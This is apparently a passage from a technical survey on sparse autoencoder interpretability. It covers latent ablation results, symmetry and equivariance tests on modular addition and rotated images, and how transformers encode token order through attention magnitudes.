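| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median logit change | Median change for controls |
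|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.0012 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

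The drop was significant in 178 of 208 layers, but most effects were tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a logit change of −0.0024 lowers the token's odds by about 0.2%, while a change of −0.3744 lowers them by 31%. The controls may also be too weak, because Cho and colleagues measured them at the positions where the single-token latent was active, and removing a control that is inactive there has no effect.

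A stricter comparison used controls whose directions were also as close as possible to the token's embedding. The single-token latents still had a larger effect in eight of nine tests. But in layer 1 of Llama, the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average and the single-token latents lowered it by 1.91, so much of the effect there seems to come from subtracting any direction close to the token's embedding.

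"Necessary" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. In an early layer, a latent for "triangle" fires on the word itself, but the logit at that position is for the next word, which is rarely "triangle" again. The results support the claim that removing these latents affects a specific output, but not that correct text prediction depends on them. The results also do little to test exclusivity.

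#### Depth

In the Gemma models, removing latents in later layers had a larger effect on the final logit. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last. Early removals caused about 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed. This may partly be because the total covers more layers after an early removal. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter.

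The change does not increase with depth in Llama, where it averaged −1.83 in layer 1 and −0.11 in layer 30. The abstract's general statement that late removals act directly on the output therefore rests mainly on the Gemma results.

#### SAE family

Cho and colleagues call the LlamaScope latents redundant because, after a latent was removed, the token's rank stayed within about twice its original value in 96–98% of cases, compared with 62–71% for most of the Gemma SAEs. Yet LlamaScope on Llama-3.1-8B also had by far the largest median change in the logit. A token can lose a third of its odds and keep its rank if it was well ahead of the tokens ranked below it. They measured the rank at the layer where they removed the latent, before later layers could compensate, so a stable rank means that the rest of the vector is enough to keep the token near its original rank.

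The LlamaScope SAEs are for Llama-based models and the others are for Gemma models, so differences between them could come from the models, although the abstract presents this as a comparison on the same base model. The comparison between GemmaScope and BatchTopK is sounder because both cover the same two Gemma models. For 627 matched tokens, removing the BatchTopK latent generally did more damage. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the latent for "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

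Another comparison varied only the number of active latents in TopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The average change shrank from −0.152 with 25 active latents to −0.036 with 100, which fits the idea that a less sparse SAE spreads the same information over more latents. This is another reason to be cautious about Menon and colleagues' null results for parts of speech, which came from an SAE with up to 128 active latents. SAEs with JumpReLU, which applies a learned threshold to each latent instead of keeping a fixed number, showed no such trend.

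## Modular addition and rotated images: when symmetric inputs share latents

An intervention tests a latent that someone has already matched to a variable. Researchers can also look for variables by comparing the latents that fire on two inputs the task treats as equivalent, such as 20 + 30 and 30 + 20. A transformer can produce the same latents for both orders before it has learned anything, so shared latents alone don't show that those latents represent the sum.

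### Invariant and equivariant latents

Let $T$ be a fixed transformation of the inputs, such as swapping two numbers or rotating an image by 90 degrees, and let $z_i(x)$ be the activation of latent $i$ on input $x$. Latent $i$ is invariant under $T$ if it fires equally on an input and its transformed version:

$$z_i(Tx) = z_i(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

A set of latents is equivariant under $T$ if each latent $i$ has a fixed partner $\pi(i)$ that takes over its activation on the transformed input:

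$$z_{\pi(i)}(Tx) = z_i(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Suppose four latents each detect an L-shaped corner in one of four orientations. Rotating the image by 90 degrees moves the activation from the first latent to the second, the second to the third, and so on. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, describes earlier studies of image models that found neurons that each detect curves at one angle, with the activation passing from one neuron to another as the image turns. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a broader definition, which only requires that the transformation determine how the activations change, so multiplication by a fixed matrix would also qualify.

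An invariant latent carries no information about which version of the input the model received. This is harmless in addition, where order doesn't matter. A model that subtracts must represent the two orders differently, even if the only difference is how strongly the same latents fire.

### Top-latent overlap and its chance level

To compare two inputs, take the sets of the $k$ most active latents on each, $S_k(x)$ and $S_k(x')$. The top-latent overlap is the share of latents that the two sets have in common:

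$$O_k(x, x') = \frac{|S_k(x) \cap S_k(x')|}{k}$$

If each input activated $k$ of an SAE's $n$ latents at random, two inputs would share $k^2/n$ latents on average. For $k = 8$ and $n = 1{,}024$, that is about 0.06 latents, an overlap of 0.008. Only about 6% of pairs would share even one latent, so six shared latents would look extraordinary.

Real latents don't fire equally often. If latent $i$ is among the top $k$ on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, two unrelated inputs share $\sum_i p_i^2$ latents on average, which is lowest when all the fractions are equal. If 90% of the latents are dead, as Gao and colleagues saw in their worst case, only 102 remain active and the average rises from 0.06 to at least 0.63. If four latents are among the top eight on every input, any two inputs share at least four. Estimating the chance level therefore requires running unrelated pairs of real inputs through the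 same SAE.

Overlap also can't detect equivariance. The four corner latents respond to rotation in a regular way, but an image of one corner and its rotated copy share no active corner latents. To test for equivariance, a researcher has to estimate the partners $\pi(i)$ on some inputs, then check on other inputs whether latent $\pi(i)$ is active after rotation when latent $i$ was active before it.

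### Why swapped numbers share latents without training

In modular addition, a model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 113. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The two numbers are equal in 113 of these, and the rest form 6,328 swapped pairs, $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$. The transformer reads three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and predicts the answer from the vector at the equals sign.

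A brief literature search found no published measurement of top-latent overlap for swapped pairs in such a model. The argument below is derived from the architecture, not from experiments.

Let $E_a$ and $E_b$ be the embeddings of the two numbers, $P_1$ and $P_2$ the vectors that mark the first and second position, and $V$ the matrix that an attention head applies to whatever it copies. If the equals sign attends to the two positions with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the head adds this vector to the stream:

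$$h(a, b) = \alpha_1 V(E_a + P_1) + \alpha_2 V(E_b + P_2) + c$$

The term $c$ is what the head copies from the equals sign itself. If both weights equal the same number $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is the same for both orders, then

$$h(a, b) = \alpha V(E_a + E_b + P_1 + P_2) + c = h(b, a)$$

In a one-layer transformer, everything after the attention step at the equals sign then receives the same vector for $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$. An SAE trained there does too, so every latent has exactly the same activation on both inputs, and the overlap is 1.

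The derivation does not require training, since it holds even when $E$, $P$ and $V$ are random. An untrained transformer also tends to have nearly equal attention weights. When its initial parameters are small, all attention scores are near zero and each of the three tokens gets about a third of the attention. High overlap on swapped pairs can therefore come from the architecture, and it does not show that the model has learned the concept of a sum or even that it can add.

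If the weights differ by position, the two orders no longer give the same vector:

$$h(a, b) - h(b, a) = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\, V(E_a - E_b)$$

Even a modest difference between the weights can leave the two orders with no latents in common. Suppose $VE_a = (2, 0)$, $VE_b = (0, 1)$ and the weights are 0.4 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. Apart from the terms that both orders share, the vector is $(0.8, 0.2)$ for $(a, b)$ and $(0.4, 0.4)$ for $(b, a)$. An SAE with $k = 1$ and the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ selects its first latent for $(a, b)$ and its third for $(b, a)$.

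The argument is also weaker for deeper models. In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at the second number may therefore contain information about the first, but not the other way round, and later layers can use this difference.

#### The closest published experiment

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, compared whole activation vectors instead of latents. They trained decoder-only transformers with four attention blocks and four MLP blocks on addition modulo 100. Across five training runs, the vectors for $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ had a higher cosine similarity than the vectors for other pairs with the same answer. They treat this as one sign, weak on its own, that the models capture commutativity, the rule that order doesn't matter.

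The comparison shows that the shared answer can't be the whole explanation, but the architecture still could be. A swapped pair contains the same two numbers, while other pairs with the same answer usually have no number in common. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a transformer represents each number identically in both orders, apart from the position encoding. They do not describe running the similarity test on an untrained model.

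They also compared the models' predictions. Just after initialisation, the models gave both orders of a pair the same answer because they gave nearly every input that answer. Agreement then fell less and later recovered faster for swapped pairs than for other pairs with the same sum. In another test, the training data left out every sum that contained one particular number. The models' answers to the two orders of such a sum still agreed more often than the 1 in 100 expected from independent guesses.

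Similar vectors would produce this agreement even if the model had no concept of commutativity. But the temporary fall shows that the symmetry in these models was not exact, since a model with identical vectors for both orders would always give the same answer for both.

### Controls for overlap

To find out whether latents represent the sum, a researcher needs pairs with the same sum but no number in common, such as (20, 30) and (10, 40). Pairs with one number in common but different sums, such as (20, 30) and (20, 77), show how much of the overlap comes from the numbers themselves. The table compares three hypothetical SAEs with $k = 8$. In the first, four latents identify each number regardless of its position. In the second, all eight identify the sum. In the third, two latents identify each number and four identify the sum.

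| Pair compared with (20, 30) | Shared latents, numbers only | Shared latents, sum only | Shared latents, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 20), swapped | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (10, 40), same sum | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| (20, 77), one number in common | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (64, 5), unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researcher can use the other pairs, but not the swapped pair, to distinguish the three SAEs. The researcher should also run all the pairs through an untrained model, with an SAE trained on that model's activations, to measure how much of each overlap exists before the model is trained.

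The swap test would be more informative in a network without this built-in symmetry. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) studies networks with separate input weights for the first and second number. The hidden layer receives $A_a + B_b$ for the input $(a, b)$ and $A_b + B_a$ for $(b, a)$, where $A$ and $B$ denote the weight vectors for the first and second positions. In an untrained network, these four vectors are random and unrelated, so swapped inputs are no more alike than any other two inputs with no number in common, and any additional overlap must come from training.

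#### How much overlap to expect for equal sums

A model that adds correctly may still show little overlap between pairs with the same sum. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan average each hidden neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum and calculate the share of the variation across inputs that remains. This share, which they call the Fourier fraction, is 1 if every neuron depends only on the sum.

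Even an ideal network scores only 2/5. In the case they discuss, each neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ and squares the result. With $u = 2\pi ka/113$ and $v = 2\pi kb/113$ for some whole number $k$,

$$(\cos u + \cos v)^2 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2u + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2v + \cos(u + v) + \cos(u - v)$$

The four waves on the right have variances of 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, and only $\cos(u + v)$ depends on the sum alone. Its share of the total variance is $0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4$.

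The neuron's activations therefore have a correlation of about 0.4 on two random pairs with the same sum, and about 0.1 on pairs with one number in common. For swapped pairs the correlation is exactly 1, because exchanging $u$ and $v$ leaves the expression unchanged, including the terms that carry no information about the sum.

Trained networks can add well with a much lower fraction. In one experiment with modulus 31, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 during training, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% in all 20 runs. A random function of the two numbers would score 1/32, or about 0.03, on average. A network can therefore learn to add well while the fraction rises only a little. All these figures are for neurons, and an SAE might separate the sum from the other terms more cleanly.

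### Numbers as waves

In modular addition, searching for a latent that correlates with the number $a$, instead of using overlap, can miss a perfect code for $a$, because trained networks tend to represent numbers as sines and cosines.

Evidence for waves comes from several architectures. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) decomposes a transformer's activations over all $113^2$ inputs into waves in the two input numbers, and most of the possible waves are absent. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports between six and eight significant frequencies in recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time. The rank of the weight matrices, the number of independent directions they use, was always twice the number of frequencies, consistent with one cosine and one sine per frequency. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the input to one neuron of a small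 transformer, plotted over all pairs of numbers, almost perfectly matches a theoretical wave of frequency 11.

Waves suit this task because they repeat, which takes care of the remainder, and because of a trigonometric identity:

$$\cos(u + v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

A network that has the cosine and sine of both numbers can combine them into a wave in the sum.

Now take a latent direction along which the activation is exactly $\cos(2\pi ka/113)$. Over the numbers from 0 to 112, the wave has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.707. Its covariance with $a$ is −0.5 at every frequency $k$ from 1 to 112. The standard deviation of $a$ is 32.6, so

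$$r = \frac{-0.5}{0.707 \times 32.6} \approx -0.02$$

The wave is an exact function of $a$, but a straight-line fit on $a$ explains only 0.05% of its variance. The corresponding sine has a correlation with $a$ of −0.78 at frequency 1 and −0.07 at frequency 11. The score depends mainly on the wave's frequency and phase (its starting point in the cycle), which do not affect how accurately the wave follows $a$.

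Waves can also make the overlap controls misleading. At frequency 11, the numbers 0 and 72 are next to each other on the wave, because $11 \times 72$ is one more than a multiple of 113. Two pairs that look unrelated may share latents because their numbers are close together on the wave.

#### Correlating with a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, treat a repeating quantity as a point on a circle. For modular addition, the two coordinates of the number $a$ would be

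$$\mathrm{circle}_k(a) = \big(\cos(2\pi ka/113),\ \sin(2\pi ka/113)\big)$$

Engels and colleagues train a linear probe to predict both coordinates from the model's activations. The same target works for a single latent. A researcher can average the latent's activation over $b$ for each value of $a$, fit the average as a weighted sum of the cosine and sine, and report the share of variance explained. Because the cosine and sine are uncorrelated over the 113 numbers, this share is

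$$R^2 = r_{\cos}^2 + r_{\sin}^2$$

and it doesn't depend on the phase. To search for the sum, the researcher replaces $a$ with $a + b$.

If the frequency is unknown, the search has to cover 56 frequencies, since higher ones repeat these. The best of the 56 would explain about 8% of the variance even if the 113 averages were random noise, so a fit has to explain more than that to be evidence of a periodic pattern.

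A latent can't match a whole wave, because its activation is never negative. A latent that equals the wave where the wave is positive and is zero elsewhere has a correlation of 0.92 with the full wave. Most latents will probably have a lower correlation. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but Engels and colleagues argue that both would have to be active together, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is more likely to learn many latents for different parts of the circle.

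Eight evenly spaced latents, with one active at a time, would reconstruct a circle with an average squared error of 5%. Yet each latent would have a correlation of only 0.52 with the wave that peaks at its own centre. The best single-latent score would therefore understate how well the eight latents together represent the variable.

Interactions between latents create a similar problem later in the network. Crosscoders are similar to SAEs, but use one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) adds a training penalty that pushes one latent to dominate the input to each neuron. In a small story-writing model, this raised the dominant latent's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. But in a one-layer transformer for modular addition, each neuron carries both a sine and a cosine part, so a single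 latent can't dominate without ruining the reconstruction.

#### Finding circles with an SAE

Before scoring latents together, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues group latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. They then rebuild each activation from one group at a time and look at the shape the results form. They also test whether the shape splits into two independent parts or into parts that are never active together, because a true circle does neither.

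In GPT-2, this method found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score that combines the two tests. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

They also tested whether larger models use such circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In the early layers, this redirected the answer almost as well as replacing the entire activation.

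The plane found by grouping SAE latents worked nearly as well as one found by a labelled probe. At layer 8, the new answer's logit was on average 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the probe. Replacing everything else with an average removes any other copy of the day, so the experiment shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer, but not that the model depends on it alone. GPT-2 has circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

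### Rotated images

Rotated images are a cleaner test of symmetry than swapped numbers. The experimenter controls the rotation exactly, and ordinary image networks have no built-in symmetry under rotation. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which gives it built-in symmetry under shifts but not rotations.

Erdogan and Lucic made images with one of eight shapes in each quadrant and rotated them in steps of 90 degrees. They trained two autoencoders, one an MLP and the other a convolutional network, to compress and rebuild the images, and studied the 256 activations in the middle. If $\psi(x)$ is the activation vector for image $x$ and $g^p x$ is the image after $p$ rotations, they looked for a single matrix $M$ such that

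$$\psi(g^p x) \approx M^p\, \psi(x)$$

The fitted matrix explained 98.7% of the variance in the rotated images' activations. Using the unrotated images' activations as the prediction explained 49% for the MLP and 5% for the convolutional network. So rotation changed both networks' activations in a nearly linear way.

The images make a linear fit easier than it sounds. Two of the eight shapes have two orientations and six have four, so with four positions there are only 112 possible pieces, and a rotation exchanges them. All the images therefore lie in a space of at most 112 dimensions. A random linear encoder with 256 outputs would almost certainly preserve that space, so a single matrix could reproduce the rotation exactly even though the encoder was untrained. The real encoders are not linear, so the good fit was not guaranteed. Repeating the fit with an untrained encoder would show how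 much of the original result came from learning.

#### Equivariant SAEs

A regular SAE may need a separate latent for every orientation of a shape. Erdogan and Lucic avoid this by training an SAE, with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, to map all rotated versions of an image to the activation of the unrotated one. The matrix then restores the rotation:

$$D\big(E(\psi(g^p x))\big) \approx \psi(x), \qquad M^p\, D\big(E(\psi(g^p x))\big) \approx \psi(g^p x)$$

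The latents are invariant because the loss trains them to be, so their overlap between rotated images is not evidence about the autoencoder. The encoder has two layers because a linear encoder sometimes failed to become invariant.

To test whether the latents are useful, Erdogan and Lucic defined 180 yes/no questions about the images. For each question, they kept the few latents that differed most between the yes and no cases, rebuilt the activations from those latents alone, and trained classifiers on the result. The table gives average F1 scores from a later version of the work, for SAEs with $k = 8$ under 90-degree rotations. The averages cover the two autoencoders and a vision transformer. The wide SAE has more latents than the regular one.

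| Question | Latents kept | Regular SAE | Wide SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Is it present in this position? | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Is the shape present? | 16 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Is it present in this position? | 16 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

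The largest gain, from 0.09 to 0.45 on orientation with a single latent, may come from extra information rather than better latents. Computing $M^p$ requires knowing $p$, and Erdogan and Lucic describe no step that estimates it from the activations, so the rebuilt vector seems to contain the correct rotation. Consistent with this, classifiers trained directly on the invariant latents did worse on questions that depend on rotation. A fairer comparison would also give the rotation to the classifiers for the other SAEs.

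Whether a shape is present doesn't depend on rotation, so the smaller gains on this question are more convincing. In the original experiments, the invariant latents sometimes matched or beat the full activations on it.

These gains can come with less accurate reconstruction. In the original experiments, the equivariant SAE reconstructed as well as the wide SAE at small $k$, but regular SAEs generally offered a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In the later experiments, equivariant SAEs reconstructed better than regular SAEs of similar width on the MLP and the convolutional network, but worse on the vision transformer and generally worse on images of galaxies and blood cells.

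#### Group crosscoders

Gorton builds the transformations into the dictionary instead. A group crosscoder reads the activation for the original image and predicts the activations for all its transformed versions. Gorton uses 16 rotations, each with and without a flip, so every latent's decoder vector has 32 blocks, one for each version of the image.

Comparing the blocks shows how a latent responds to rotation. If all the blocks were the same, the latent would describe something unchanged by rotation. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the blocks of a curve latent matched only after a full turn. Those of a line latent also matched after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down. To find latents that are rotated or reflected copies of one another, Gorton shifts the blocks of one latent's decoder vector and takes the highest cosine similarity with another latent's decoder vector.

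In a two-dimensional map based on this similarity, the latents form clearer families than those of a standard SAE. But the comparison is uneven, because the map for the standard SAE uses plain cosine similarity, which can't detect rotated copies. The dictionary also grows with the number of transformations, whereas Erdogan and Lucic's method needs only one matrix for any number of rotations.

Gorton describes an earlier method that would also work for an existing SAE in a small transformer. The researcher records each latent's activation on every transformed version of every input, then checks whether one latent's record matches another's after the same rearrangement of the versions. The method tests the definition of equivariance directly and requires no new dictionary, but Gorton gives no results for it.

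## Ordered pairs: the same latents at different strengths

A model that copies two numbers, unlike one that adds them, must represent which came first, because it has to output "20, 30" for "20, 30" and "30, 20" for "30, 20". The two inputs can still activate exactly the same latents, because the strengths of those latents can encode the order.

### Copying two tokens through one vector

*Order by Scale* (2025) describes this in a small attention-only transformer, meaning one without MLPs. The model receives an ordered pair of tokens, called a bigram, and must output both in the same order. All information about the pair has to pass through a single vector of fixed size. Without this bottleneck, the model could copy each token directly from the input and would never have to represent the pair as a whole.

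An attention head's weights sum to one, as *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) notes, so its output is a weighted average of the vectors it copies. Let $v_a$ and $v_b$ be the vectors a head copies for tokens $a$ and $b$. If it gives 70% of its attention to the first token and 30% to the second, the two orders produce

$$h(a, b) = 0.7\,v_a + 0.3\,v_b, \qquad h(b, a) = 0.3\,v_a + 0.7\,v_b$$

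In modular addition, unequal attention weights broke the symmetry between the two input orders. With ordered pairs, those unequal weights make it possible to distinguish the two orders. *Order by Scale* found that the trained model represents order by the relative magnitudes of the two vectors in a sum, rather than by separate directions for first and second place.

Suppose $v_a$ and $v_b$ are perpendicular and have length one. The two inputs are then $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, and their cosine similarity is

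$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.42}{0.58} \approx 0.72$$

An SAE with one latent per token and $k = 2$ activates the latents for $a$ and $b$ on both inputs, so the top-latent overlap is 1. The inputs are very similar by both measures, but the token order can be recovered without error from the latents' strengths, because the stronger latent belongs to the first token. The pair $(a, a)$ is also easy to recognise, since it activates a single latent at full strength.

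The relative size of the two strengths matters more than either value alone. If the head gave 40% of its attention to other positions and split the rest in the same proportions, the strengths would be 0.42 and 0.18. Comparing them would still give the right order, but a rule that calls a token first when its strength exceeds 0.5 would fail. *Order by Scale* contrasts this relative code with absolute codes, in which a vector's size carries information by itself. Earlier researchers had reported absolute codes in recurrent networks under the name "onion representations".

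### Separate directions for first and second place

Before this experiment, there were good theoretical reasons to expect a different code. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, surveyed ways a network might combine vectors to represent relations. They pointed out that a plain sum cannot represent order, because a duck vector plus a capybara vector is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck.

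Additive matrix binding solves this with two fixed, different matrices $A$ and $B$. The pair $(x, y)$ becomes

$$r = Ax + By$$

If $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, the directions $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ for the same token are usually almost perpendicular. The dot product of $r$ with $Av_i$ then shows whether token $i$ is first, and the dot product with $Bv_i$ shows whether it is second.

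Four dimensions are enough for an example with two tokens. Let $a = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1, 0, 0)$, let $A$ leave every vector unchanged, and let $B$ exchange the first two coordinates with the last two. Then $(a, b)$ becomes $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and $(b, a)$ becomes $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is zero, compared with 0.72 for the weighted sum.

A transformer could build this code with two attention heads, one attending to the first token and the other to the second, because each head applies its own matrix to what it copies. A single head applies the same matrix $V$ to both tokens, so it can distinguish them only by its attention weights. If those weights are fixed, position vectors don't help, because these vectors add the same constant in both orders.

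In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas, the magnitude code is the special case $A = 0.7V$ and $B = 0.3V$, so the two schemes are ends of a range. Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that different heads' matrices are not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal, so a real model might fall between the two. A latent for $a$ might then fire strongly when $a$ is first and weakly when it is second, while other latents respond to only one position.

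Additive binding needs two directions per token, which leaves less room in the space and increases interference. The magnitude code needs one, but later layers must be able to distinguish a strength of 0.7 from one of 0.3.

### What an SAE should find under each scheme

Wattenberg and Viégas consider additive binding in an idealised case where the features are sparse, independent and nearly perpendicular. A capable SAE trained on sums $x + Ay$ would find the $m$ original directions $v_i$ and $m$ further directions $Av_i$. They call these duplicates echo features, because $v_i$ and $Av_i$ represent the same concept in different positions. An ordered list of three items would give three copies of each feature.

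They also discuss binding by outer product, which represents a pair by the matrix $xy^\top$, compressed to fit into the model's vector. Each ordered pair of tokens then has its own direction. The table gives the ideal outcome for 100 tokens.

| Scheme | Latents | Active on each pair | Shared by $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative magnitude | 100 | 2 | Both |
| Additive matrix binding | 200 | 2 | None |
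| Outer product | 10,000 | 1 | None |

An actual SAE's latents may match the model's scheme less closely, because they also depend on the SAE's settings. With $k = 1$ and one latent per token, an SAE would keep only the first token's latent and lose the second token. With $k = 1$ and about 10,000 latents, it could give each ordered pair its own latent and reconstruct the pair exactly. The dictionary would then look as if the model had used an outer product, even though the model stored order in the strengths. High overlap between swapped pairs is therefore evidence about the model's code only if the SAE's settings also allowed low overlap.

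Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for echo features by testing whether one linear transformation pairs up many redundant latents. Such latents would be equivariant under the swap, with "$a$ first" and "$a$ second" as partners.

Latents in the magnitude code have no such fixed partners. Swapping $a$ and $b$ exchanges the activations of their two latents, but swapping $a$ and $c$ pairs the latent for $a$ with a different one. With three or more tokens, no single matrix can turn every pair's vector into its swapped version. The vectors for $(a, b)$ and $(a, c)$ differ by $0.3(v_b - v_c)$ before the swap and by $0.7(v_b - v_c)$ after it, so the matrix would have to stretch $v_b - v_c$. To swap $(b, a)$ and $(c, a)$, it would have to shrink the same vector. A linear fit like the one Erdogan and Lucic used for rotated images would therefore fail here, even though the vectors represent order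 perfectly.

#### Two latents for one concept

Echo features could also mislead a researcher who wants to control the model. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each token's vector $t_i$ a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, giving $t_i + At_{i-1}$. If the model has a direction $v$ for toxic content, the layer's output has two such directions, $v$ for the current token and $Av$ for the previous one.

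A probe trained only on a harmless last word might rely on $Av$, since the toxic word came earlier. But if the model's next word depends more on $v$, removing $Av$ would do little. They call this a predict/control discrepancy and say their analysis is speculative. For small transformers, the example suggests another reason a latent with an excellent score for a task variable might fail an intervention test: the model may depend more on an echo of the same variable.

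### What on/off scores miss

*Order by Scale* presents its result as a challenge to the common view that a transformer's features are binary and independent. Many of the scores used to match latents treat a latent as either on or off.

Ten tokens form 90 ordered pairs of different tokens, and the two tokens in each pair have strengths of 0.7 and 0.3. The latent for $a$ fires on the 18 pairs that contain $a$, and $a$ comes first in nine of them.

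| Variable | F1, any activation counts as on | F1, on above 0.5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ is in the pair | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| $a$ comes first | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| $a$ comes second | 0.67 | 0 | 0.30 |

With the threshold at zero, the latent looks like a perfect detector of the token and a poor detector of its place. With the threshold at 0.5, it looks like a perfect detector of the place and a poor detector of the token. A search that keeps the best threshold for each variable would find both matches, but each describes only part of what the latent does. The correlation uses the activation strengths, but it is the same for "in the pair" and "comes first", so it doesn't show which description is better. The average activation is 0.7 when $a$ comes first, 0.3 when $a$ comes second and 0 when $a$ is absent, which shows that the latent responds to the token in both places,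 but more strongly in the first.

### A latent that follows the model's attention

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) reports graded latents in SAEs trained on the copying model. The activation values of these latents correspond to different orderings of the pair. In one SAE, a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attends to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004.

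The attention difference is a quantity inside the model rather than a task variable, because it can't be computed from the input and the rules alone. This makes it a more direct target if the model stores order through its attention weights. Its correlation of 0.807 with the latent leaves 35% of the latent's variance unexplained.

Some of that may be unavoidable if the model sometimes attends more to the second input, because the difference is then negative and the latent's activation can't be. If the difference were normally distributed around zero, even a latent that equalled it whenever it was positive would have a correlation of only 0.86 with it. A second latent could represent the negative differences, and it could be among the 2% of latents with correlations above 0.004.

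The figure of 0.004 is so low that it is probably weak evidence of how the computation is divided among the other latents. On 10,000 independent inputs, an active latent with no relation to the attention difference would typically show a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction by chance. The sample would need about 340,000 inputs for 98% of such latents to fall below 0.004. A large share of dead latents would also explain the figure, because a latent that never fires can't correlate with anything.

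#### Why one latent can serve every pair

The simple version of the magnitude code predicts one latent per token, not a latent that measures the attention difference for all pairs. In the example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is always 0.4, so no latent can correlate with it. The copying model must therefore divide its attention differently from one input to another.

This variation may give the SAE a shared direction to learn. Let $\delta = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ be the difference between the two attention weights, and suppose the head attends only to the two inputs, so that the weights sum to one. If the model marks positions with the vectors $P_1$ and $P_2$, the head's output contains

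$$\alpha_1 V P_1 + \alpha_2 V P_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} V(P_1 + P_2) + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\, V(P_1 - P_2)$$

The first term is constant. The second points along $V(P_1 - P_2)$ whatever the two tokens are, and its size is proportional to $\delta$. A latent with this direction would vary with the attention difference on every pair.

This explanation comes from the attention formula, not from the experiment. A researcher could check it by comparing the latent's decoder direction with $V(P_1 - P_2)$, which depends only on the model's weights. A close match would complicate the claim that the model has no separate feature for order. The relative strengths of the token vectors would still encode the order, but another direction would also indicate which input received more attention, and later layers could use that direction.

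#### Scaling the latent

The graded-latents study scaled the latent's activation to test whether the latent affects the output. The model then swapped 49.8% of all outputs, and 77.8% of those where the latent was active.

Multiplying an activation of zero has no effect, so all the swaps must come from inputs where the latent was active. The two percentages therefore imply that it was active for about 64% of outputs (0.498/0.778). A latent for one token could not be active that often unless the vocabulary had only about three tokens, so this one must respond to something many pairs share.

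A swap is also a fairly specific effect. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, a random disturbance would more easily replace the second token with a third than reverse the first two. Replacing $b$ with $c$ takes a push of 0.21 along the line from $b$ to $c$, while reversing $a$ and $b$ takes 0.28 along the line from $a$ to $b$. The high swap rate is therefore good evidence that the latent influences order. Scaling a control latent that is active about as often would show how many swaps come from disturbance alone.

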